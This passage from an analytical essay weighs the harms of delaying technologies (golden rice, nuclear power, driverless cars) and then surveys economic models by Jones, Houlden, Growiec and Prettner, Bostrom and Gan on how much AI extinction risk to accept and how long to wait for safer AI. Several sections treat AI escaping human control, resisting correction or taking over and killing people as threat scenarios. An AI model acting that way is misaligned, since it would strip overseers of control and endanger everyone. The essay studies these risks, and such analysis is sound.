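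The estimate assumes that golden rice would have been ready for farmers in 2002, which critics dispute. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answered that experienced breeders had expected that date and that regulation slowed the breeding. Developers had to win approval for one genetically modified line and then cross it into local varieties. Testing many lines at once would have been faster, but the rules made that very expensive.

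This answer explains why some of the technical delay was also regulatory, but it is only partly convincing, because breeders' hopes in 2000 are weak evidence of what they would have achieved by 2002. If the rice would not have been ready until 2010, almost all of the loss in that decade disappears, because farmers would only just have begun to plant it.

Critics also pointed to other remedies, such as vitamin supplements and more varied diets. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that golden rice would be unnecessary if cheap alternatives were available everywhere, but they note that vitamin A deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The $199 million measures how much harm India's government would have had to fear from golden rice to choose to wait. The model does not show whether that fear was reasonable, so it does not settle whether India was wrong to wait.

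### Nuclear power and the shutdown in Japan

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many more people would have died if fossil fuels had produced the electricity that nuclear plants generated from 1971 to 2009. They multiplied that amount of electricity by the average number of deaths that air pollution from fossil fuels causes per unit of electricity.

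One study's central estimate is that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths, according to the abstract quoted in Scientific American's *Nuclear Power May Have Saved 1.8 Million Lives*. The study also estimates that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013). By these estimates, nuclear power prevented about 375 times as many deaths as it caused. The high estimate is over 7.5 million deaths prevented, and the largest uncertainty is how many people fossil fuels kill per unit of electricity, according to *Life-saving case for nuclear* in World Nuclear News, an industry publication.

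These figures describe the benefit of the nuclear plants that countries built. Accelerationists need a different number, the deaths that resulted because opposition prevented or delayed other plants. That number depends on how many more plants companies would have built without the opposition, given their price, and on which fuel those plants would have replaced. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power would prevent between 420,000 and 7 million deaths by 2050, depending on the fuel it replaces, according to Popular Science's *Over Time, Nuclear Power Would Kill Fewer People Than Petroleum*.

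Japan comes closer to a real test because it shut down working plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, all of its nuclear plants stopped, and power companies bought fossil fuels to replace them. Electricity prices rose, more in some regions than in others. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these differences in their 2019 paper *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. They found that households used less electricity when prices rose, and that more people then died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was about 4,600.

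They compare this with the accident, which killed more than 1,200 people through the evacuation and may eventually kill about 130 through radiation. This does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other plants could only prevent another accident, so the right comparison is with the chance of one happening and the number of people it would kill. The government could also have kept the plants closed and paid for poor households' heating, which would have prevented some of the deaths.

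### Driverless cars that are only slightly safer

In *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, simulated how a future delay in allowing driverless cars would affect road deaths in the United States. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tested each rule in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars and how quickly the cars improved.

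Over 30 years, waiting to release the cars never saved lives overall, and in some futures it led to more than half a million extra deaths. Early release prevents some crashes straight away, because each car is slightly safer. Developers also learn from cars on the road, so the cars become very safe sooner, and people have more time to replace their old cars.

The first rule assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove it. A company that overestimated its cars' safety could release ones that were worse than human drivers. A terrible early crash might also turn the public against the cars and slow their spread. The simulation supports early release of a product that is known to be somewhat safer, not one that is only promising.

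### What the cases can show

Delay did harm in all four cases. In Japan, researchers could detect the harm in death records, even though no death certificate would have listed electricity prices as a cause. Delay can also do more harm than it prevents. Peltzman's results support this for new drugs, and it is very likely true of nuclear power wherever coal replaced it.

The size of the harm from each delay is much less certain, because each study had to guess what would have happened without it. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) recommends three comparisons for drugs: the United States before and after 1962, the United States and other countries, and approved and unapproved uses of the same drug. These comparisons are better than a guess, but none of them randomly assigns who has to wait, as a trial would.

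The choice of cases also favours the accelerationists. People look for deaths caused by a delay when the delayed technology has turned out to be useful. The people saved when a regulator stops something harmful are just as hard to see. Nobody can identify the American children who were born healthy because their mothers could not buy thalidomide. A fair average would include such cases, and judging by Vioxx, a few of them could outweigh many ordinary delays.

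### Where advanced AI differs

The most important difference from advanced AI is that people could correct their mistakes with these technologies. Merck took Vioxx off the market, and a carmaker can recall a faulty model. The harm was terrible for the victims but limited. Kalra and Groves's case for early release depends on this, because developers can learn from a crash only if they survive it. If advanced AI escaped human control, people might be unable to withdraw it. This favours more caution, and some economic models treat such irreversible losses as a special case.

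The difference is smaller for present models. The attack on Hugging Face did harm, but OpenAI could pause its training and add safeguards. When failures are of that size, developers can learn things from gradual release that they could not learn by waiting. The lesson from driverless cars therefore applies best to weaker models, and less well as models become harder to stop.

In the golden rice model, delaying an irreversible decision is worthwhile because the government expects to learn whether its fears are justified. An AI slowdown is likewise worthwhile only if people use the time for research, evaluations or better safeguards.

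The possible harms and benefits are also both larger for AI. By the earlier estimate, people alive today would lose 332 billion years of life to extinction, so each percentage point of extinction risk equals an expected loss of about 3.3 billion years, more than 2,000 times the loss attributed to the golden rice delay. In the earlier example, where AI would avert 20 million deaths a year and give each patient 10 more years, a one-year delay would lose 200 million life-years, about 140 times the golden rice loss. The ratio of benefit to harm in past cases is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for AI.

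People also knew more about the benefits of the older technologies, though their knowledge was incomplete. Japan's reactors were already producing electricity, and British doctors were already prescribing some of the drugs that Americans lacked. But nobody had grown golden rice at scale in India, and the driverless cars in the simulation did not exist. Much of what advanced AI might do for medicine is still a forecast, and no AI-discovered drug has yet won approval. This uncertainty is a reason to discount confident claims about how many people a slowdown would kill, which favours somewhat more caution. It does not justify counting the loss as zero, because the benefits could also be larger than expected.

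When one country held back a technology, others often went ahead with it. This limited the loss, since patients elsewhere still got new drugs, and it let cautious governments learn from the results abroad. Americans, for example, learned about the dangers of thalidomide from birth defects in Europe. In a worldwide AI slowdown, everyone would wait for the benefits, and no country could learn from another that went first. The losses from a coordinated delay would therefore be greater than the historical cases suggest, which favours less caution.

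If only one country slowed AI development, the rest of the world would still get the benefits, but that country would not be protected as the United States was from thalidomide. Unlike a drug, which harms the people who take it, an AI that escaped control abroad could harm people everywhere. A country would therefore gain less safety by slowing down alone than the historical cases suggest.

Earlier restrictions also lasted a long time. Congress removed the FDA's 180-day limit in 1962 and didn't bring back deadlines until 30 years later, and India had still not approved golden rice in 2016. An AI slowdown with no end date could last a decade even if its supporters intended it to last a year. This is a reason to be less wary of short delays with a fixed end than of open-ended ones, since a fixed end forces a government to decide again and give its reasons in public.

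## Economic models of acceptable extinction risk

None of those older technologies could have killed everyone. To weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction, economists use welfare models to measure income and survival on one scale. The best-known model comes from *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. The figures below are from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

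The model imagines a planner who decides for everybody and wants the highest expected welfare. A utility function gives each level of consumption a number for how good a year at that level is, and being dead counts as zero. Extra consumption always adds something, but it adds less the richer people already are. A parameter called gamma, or risk aversion, says how quickly the additions shrink. At a gamma of 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Above 1, utility has a ceiling that even infinite consumption cannot exceed. With today's consumption set to 1, the function is

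u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

The constant ū measures how good it is to be alive at all. Jones bases it on a standard American estimate that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times average yearly consumption, which he puts at $40,000.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simplest version, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while AI is running and doesn't grow otherwise. Each year of running the AI also carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. Consumption then rises to e^(0.10T) times today's level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T).

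If one more year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption but carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, the extra year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times yearly consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). A year of life is initially worth 6 times yearly consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money.

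How fast the value of a year of life rises with consumption depends on gamma. With logarithmic utility, it is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, so the planner accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At a gamma of 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher. The planner switches AI off after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4 per cent. At a gamma of 3, the planner switches it off after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2 per cent.

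Jones calls his figures for the yearly risk "completely made up", and a small change in them can reverse the result. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even the planner with logarithmic utility never switches AI on.

### Why curvature matters so much

To see the effect of gamma, suppose people can either keep today's consumption forever, which has a utility of 6 a year, or gamble once on being richer forever. If they lose, everyone dies. The table gives the largest chance of extinction at which the gamble is worth taking.

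| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

At a gamma of 2, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it to 7, so the first doubling provides half of the possible gain. With logarithmic utility, every doubling adds the same amount, so the planner keeps accepting extinction risk in exchange for more growth.

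### What happens if AI also cures diseases

Jones's second version uses a more realistic alternative, in which consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. AI either raises this rate permanently to 10 per cent or produces a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the technology. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The next table gives the highest risk that the planner accepts.

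| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a gamma of 2, infinite wealth is worth an extinction risk of at most 7.1 per cent, half the limit in the single gamble. AI adds less here because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway.

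Halving mortality matters far more to the risk-averse planners, because longer lives do not run into the ceiling on utility. As Jones puts it, mortality and extinction are "in the same units". The planner effectively discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, and half of that comes from the chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 per cent, which makes a constant stream of future welfare worth a third more. That gain alone would justify about a 25 per cent chance of losing everything, and at a gamma of 3, faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only about one percentage point.

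Giving more weight to the distant future widens the gap between the risks accepted for a singularity with cures and one without. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, a planner with a gamma of 3 accepts a 91 per cent risk with cures but only 0.9 per cent without them. With cures, future people would also live longer, and more of them would be alive at any time. Jones assumes an answer to the ethical question of whether a larger population is a benefit in itself.

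### Postponed income and postponed cures

The same model can also be used to calculate how much a one-year delay of AI must reduce extinction risk to break even. If the risk is small, this reduction depends on which benefits the delay postpones.

| Gamma | Break-even if AI brings only 10% growth | Break-even if AI only halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 points | 0.50 points |
| 2 | 0.20 points | 0.50 points |
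| 3 | 0.11 points | 0.50 points |

The figure for cures is the same in every row because a year of waiting adds half a percentage point to everyone's chance of dying, however much they value money. In a population of 8.3 billion, that is about 41 million deaths a year, twice the 20 million in the earlier example. If the cures reached patients 15 years after AI arrived, discounting would lower the figure for cures from 0.50 to about 0.40 percentage points.

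For people with logarithmic utility, postponed income is a larger loss than postponed cures. For more risk-averse people, the loss from postponed cures is 2.5 to 4.5 times the loss from postponed income. When gamma is 2, even a one-year delay to infinite wealth is worth only 0.29 percentage points of extinction risk. For people with these preferences, the number of deaths AI would prevent matters much more than whether it would add 3 or 15 percentage points to growth, but there is still little clinical evidence on how many deaths it would prevent.

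### Houlden's pause

Jones says it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk, but he leaves this option out of his calculations. Tom Houlden added it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of Jones's work written for the effective altruism movement. Houlden also assumed that the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year with AI switched off. In one case, that change alone cut the time AI would be used from 37 years to 15, because switching it off no longer meant giving up all growth.

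He then tested a six-month pause, assuming that AI would bring 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that the pause would cut that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In the most favourable case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27 per cent; in others, it lowered that value by up to about 0.4 per cent. The pause helped only when gamma was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. A planner with a low gamma is less cautious and runs AI for many more years, and so benefits from the lower yearly risk for longer.

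Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27 per cent. He first concluded that no pause was worthwhile unless the risk fell quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had selected a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones without checking whether a very different length would be better still. With the corrected code, he found that a pause is worthwhile in more cases. He left the old table in the post, and it understates the case for pausing.

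Houlden warns against taking his numbers literally. He assumes the rate at which risk falls during a pause, and he points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research at the same time.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a similar model but reach a far more cautious result. They consider AI that does every job better than people, takes over the important decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. With a gamma of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3 per cent, their planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 per cent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 per cent.) At the same gamma, the acceptable risk is about 10 per cent in Jones's second version, where AI raises growth by less and brings no cures.

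Most of this gap comes from how much each model values a year of life. Jones chooses ū to match the $10 million estimate. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant and instead set utility to zero at a consumption of 1, which they describe as the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption were $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. In their model, a year of life is worth about 430 times yearly consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's. At Jones's consumption of $40,000, that would be about $17 million for each year of life.

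The other large difference is that their model does not allow for AI reducing ordinary mortality. The table shows their result recalculated with each of Jones's assumptions, keeping their growth rates, discount rate and gamma. The 3 per cent discount rate is assumed to include mortality, so cutting mortality by half a percentage point lowers the rate to 2.5 per cent.

| Assumptions | Highest accepted risk |
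|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's own | 0.28% |
| A year of life worth 6 times yearly consumption | 16% |
| Their value of life, but half a point less mortality | 17% |
| Both changes | 30% |

Either change raises the accepted risk more than fiftyfold. If the survival minimum were a fiftieth of today's consumption, which is more believable, the planner would accept a risk of about 9 per cent even without cures. The 0.28 per cent figure therefore depends on a value of life about 70 times the usual estimate, and is weak evidence for how cautious a typical risk-averse person should be.

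There may still be good reasons to fear extinction more than these corrections suggest. Jones's model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people disagree. Growiec and Prettner add that humanity can recover from individual deaths by having children, but cannot recover from extinction. A planner who gave this enough weight could arrive at a figure close to Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 per cent, though they did not derive it that way.

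They also examine dangers that come later, such as an AI that serves people well at first, then changes and resists correction. In their main case, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for fast growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the danger kept increasing as consumption grew, the planner would never accept it.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

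Spending money on safety, like slowing development, can reduce the risk from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much should be spent on making it safe. He starts from Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

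In Jones's main case, AI poses a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These estimates exclude any benefit to future generations.

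These percentages appear to be too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per American. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula in this draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but includes only one year of the ten-year programme's cost. If all ten years are included, a 1 per cent risk justifies no spending at his assumed effectiveness, a 5 per cent risk justifies about 8 per cent of GDP a year, and a 10 per cent risk justifies the original 15.8 per cent.

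Jones's conclusion that the world should spend heavily therefore holds only if the risk is well above 1 per cent. Many experts believe it is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even a far smaller programme would be a large increase on current spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

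Where spending can reduce extinction risk, it sacrifices much less welfare than delay does, especially for risk-averse people. At a gamma of 2, giving up a tenth of one year's consumption reduces welfare as much as adding about 0.03 percentage points of extinction risk. A one-year delay to treatments that would halve mortality reduces welfare as much as adding 0.5 percentage points. If both removed the same amount of risk, the planner should spend the money rather than delay.

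In Jones's formula, the amount of risk removed depends only on total spending, so twice the budget for half as long has the same effect. This is plausible for work that many teams can do at once, such as testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour, or for safety research that lacks computing power. It is much less plausible when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when researchers need time to see how a model behaves in use. Safety research may also have weak links, as software development does, and no budget lets researchers gain experience with models that don't exist yet.

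### Unequal gains, unknown risks and partial failures

A model with a single planner does not show how rich and poor people would disagree. In Jones's first version, with a gamma of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a person with average consumption would stop after four and a half years. Someone with half the average would continue for about 11 years and accept an 11 per cent risk of extinction. Someone with twice the average would never start, because a year of their life is already worth 13 times their yearly consumption. This assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If most of the income went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would bear the risk without the gain that made it worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner note that a few company heads and politicians will probably make the actual decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

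The models also treat the probability of extinction as known. Suppose AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk. The average risk is 5 per cent, just above the 4.9 per cent maximum that Jones's planner accepts for 10 per cent growth at a gamma of 2, so the planner rejects AI for good. But if a year of testing could reveal which case is true, the planner could wait and then go ahead if AI proved safe. A model that uses only the average risk leaves out the value of waiting for that information.

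The main calculations also largely ignore outcomes between success and extinction. Growiec and Prettner include scenarios where people survive but permanently lose control, but they count these as equivalent to extinction. Jones's planner would accept a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction, but a 9.3 per cent chance of a failure that left people with lives half as good as they would have had without AI. The limit would fall to 2.5 per cent if failure made people's lives as bad as they would have been good without AI. A partial success, in which AI raised growth from 2 to 3 per cent but cured no diseases, would be worth a risk of only 1.5 per cent.

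## Models of how long to wait for safer AI

Jones's models are mainly about how much risk to accept. In other models, the assumption is that someone will build superintelligence sooner or later, and the question is when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but in the meantime people go on dying and humanity remains exposed to other dangers.

The simplest of these models, which Bostrom summarises alongside his own, includes only two dangers. One is a constant yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, which superintelligence would remove. The other is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence destroys humanity, which falls as safety research advances. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the research raises the chance of a successful launch by a proportion larger than the yearly chance of destruction from other causes. The best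 time to launch is when the two are equal.

Suppose the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background danger is 0.1 per cent a year. When the launch risk is 5 per cent, another year of research raises the chance of success from 95 to 95.5 per cent. That gain is about five times the loss from the background danger during the year. The gain and the loss become equal when the launch risk is about 0.9 per cent. If the launch risk started at 20 per cent, it would take 29 years to fall to that level.

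A government that believed it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would, by the same rule, launch advanced AI at a risk of nearly 9 per cent. Leaders who feel threatened therefore have a reason to launch it much earlier than would be best for humanity.

### An operation now, later or never

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the lives of people who already exist. He compares the choice of whether and when to develop advanced AI to that of a heart patient who can refuse an operation, have it now, or wait for a more skilful surgeon while the disease gets worse. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because refusing the operation, unlike refusing to play roulette, leaves a person in danger.

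He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He uses the same life expectancies as before, 40 more years without it and about 1,400 with rejuvenation medicine. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on rejuvenation. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. These limits apply only if the alternative is never having superintelligence. Someone who can wait for a safer launch should usually accept much less risk.

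Bostrom therefore adds time. Let p₀ be the launch risk today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula is equivalent to waiting until the launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). At that point, another year of waiting would save as many lives through research as it would lose through delay.

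Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the death rates that match his two life expectancies. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is 8.1 months, which lowers the launch risk to 18.6 per cent. The wait is short because the gain and loss from waiting are nearly equal from the start. The first year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch.

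If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, r is 0.693 and the best wait is 3.9 years. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, far more than the death rate, and the risk at launch is 3.4 per cent.

In Bostrom's model, faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent, because researchers finish most of the work quickly. Waits of several decades appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. A reader who re-ran the model pointed out that one of the published figures for such cases is wrong. With a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait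 is 31.4 years, not 14.3.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes what people value. In the table, each column adds one assumption to those before it.

| Starting risk and its yearly fall | Years of life only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | Launch at once | 4.4 months |
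| 20%, falling by 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the optimal wait because most of the years that rejuvenation would add are centuries away and count for little, while the near-term years people could lose keep nearly all their value. A large enough improvement in quality of life reverses this effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start early.

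With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies that it is always better to wait while the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life would be after launch. If the improvement is large enough, the aim is to maximise the chance of living to enjoy it, and above 34 per cent another year of research raises that chance.

Risk aversion here concerns years of life, not money. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. A risk-averse person values the first extra decades of life more than the last ones, so they wait longer for safer AI.

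These preferences have little effect on the best wait when safety research is fast. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, the best wait is between 3.2 and 3.9 years whichever preferences are assumed. When research is slow, they can lengthen the best wait from 14 years to 76. The speed of safety research therefore deserves more attention than the choice of discount rate, but it is also harder to know.

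### A short pause at the end

Safety research may advance faster at some stages than at others. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will still work on it. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that stage, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

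In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25 per cent over the following year, 5 per cent a year for the next five years and 2 per cent a year after that. A risk that starts at 20 per cent drops to 14 per cent after 3.6 months and to about 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years, when the planner launches. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point, while people would keep dying at the same rate.

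If the system would normally be five years away, and safety research advances by 5 per cent a year until then, a planner who could also speed up development would skip those five years and still pause for 1.3 years at the end. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been too early, though he wants one to begin before models reach critical capabilities.

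Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them. His advice also depends on developers pausing once they have a superintelligent system, when the commercial and military rewards for continuing will be greatest. He notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If developers rushed to build the system and then failed to pause, people would face the full launch risk sooner, without any of the research that was supposed to reduce it.

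Testing can also be more useful than a fixed date. Bostrom supposes that the planner does not know the true risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. The planner runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. In the scenario above, tests lengthen the average delay from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. With tests, the delay averages 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it is 99 per cent. In another scenario, tests shorten the delay by two years because good results let the planner launch safe systems earlier. This supports Amodei's call for evaluators inside each company, provided that a bad result can stop a launch.

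### A death rate three times too high

Bostrom's formula assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but by his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the true share is about 0.75 per cent. The figures differ because he converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a constant rate gives the right average but far too many deaths in the next few years. The error doesn't affect the 97 per cent limit, which depends only on the averages, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to wait a few years.

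The next table applies Bostrom's formula to lower death rates. Only the row with his 2.5 per cent rate gives his own results. In one row, the death rate starts at 0.75 per cent and rises by 3.7 per cent a year as people now alive grow older, which keeps their average remaining life at 40 years. The 0.1 per cent row counts only extinction from other causes, as in the simplest model.

| Yearly danger while waiting | Best wait if a 20% risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if a 50% risk halves every year |
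|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 8.1 months | 3.9 years |
| 0.75%, rising as people age | 8.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 0.75%, constant | 11.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1%, extinction only | 29 years | 8.4 years |

When safety research is slow, using a more realistic, rising death rate makes the best wait about twelve times as long and reduces the launch risk from 18.6 per cent to about 8 per cent. Bostrom's preference for short waits still holds when safety research is fast.

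His assumption that AI would reverse ageing has a similar effect. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait in the slow case would be nearly 11 years, even at his death rate of 2.5 per cent. A lag between the launch and the treatments matters much less. If the treatments took ten years to reach patients, the best wait would rise only from 8 months to 9, because delaying the launch would delay the treatments too.

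The exact date also matters less than the formula suggests. The reader who corrected Bostrom's published figure also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the slow case, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years. This calculation uses Bostrom's death rate, so it probably overstates the sacrifice. The two dates are about ten years apart but give similar life expectancies, so a modest concern for anything besides one's own lifespan can change which one a person prefers.

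### Other ways to live longer, and fates other than death

Several readers objected that Bostrom treats superintelligence as practically the only way to escape death from ageing. He does consider a case in which some other medical advance lowers everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. In the scenario with the pause at the end, a starting risk of 50 per cent would then justify waiting 6.3 years instead of 1.3. But he assigns no probability to such an advance, so he leaves it out of his main results.

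He replies that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving people after death would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks today's preservation methods may already be good enough, but hardly anyone has signed up for them in decades, and longevity research has been slow. He adds that weaker AI might speed up that research, which he considers another reason to pause late. This is a fair defence of his forecast, but it also suggests putting more money into longevity research while superintelligence is delayed, a policy his formula cannot evaluate.

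The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's formula, a failed launch kills everyone, but he notes in a footnote that the launch risk can more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. An AI takeover that had a 20 per cent chance of happening but would kill only half of humanity would then count as a 10 per cent risk. At his death rate and with slow research, that would favour launching at once. This reading makes sense only if the survivors would still receive the benefits, 1,400 years of good health, under an AI that had just killed four billion people.

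One critic argues that attempts to align AI that narrowly fail could leave most people in permanent servitude, either to the AI or to the few people who controlled it. Some lives might then be worse than death, and adding such outcomes to the model would favour longer waits. If AI's owners kept its benefits for themselves, the average gain in life expectancy would shrink. Bostrom's calculation excludes both possibilities, as well as the interests of future generations. He says he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a fuller ethical view.

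### Where the safety has to come from

Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress without modelling the work that produces it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer that must divide its computing power among serving customers, research into stronger AI and safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases his main scenario on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland's estimates.

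The group has proposed four ways to slow a frontier developer, as Gan reports them:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which all computing power serves customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent;
- a rule that AI research may use only models that are at least nine months old;
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1 per cent a month, which outside assessors would judge.

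Gan studies a regulator that promises to cap the monthly danger and to delay any level of capability by no more than 12 months, since a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection comes from safety research, which nobody knows.

The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The hazard rate at any moment is

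hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from the latest advance) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by 0.69. Moving more slowly does not by itself reduce the total danger from the advances themselves, because the developer still goes through each of them, and it means spending more months with each dangerous model. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if researchers use the time to raise S enough.

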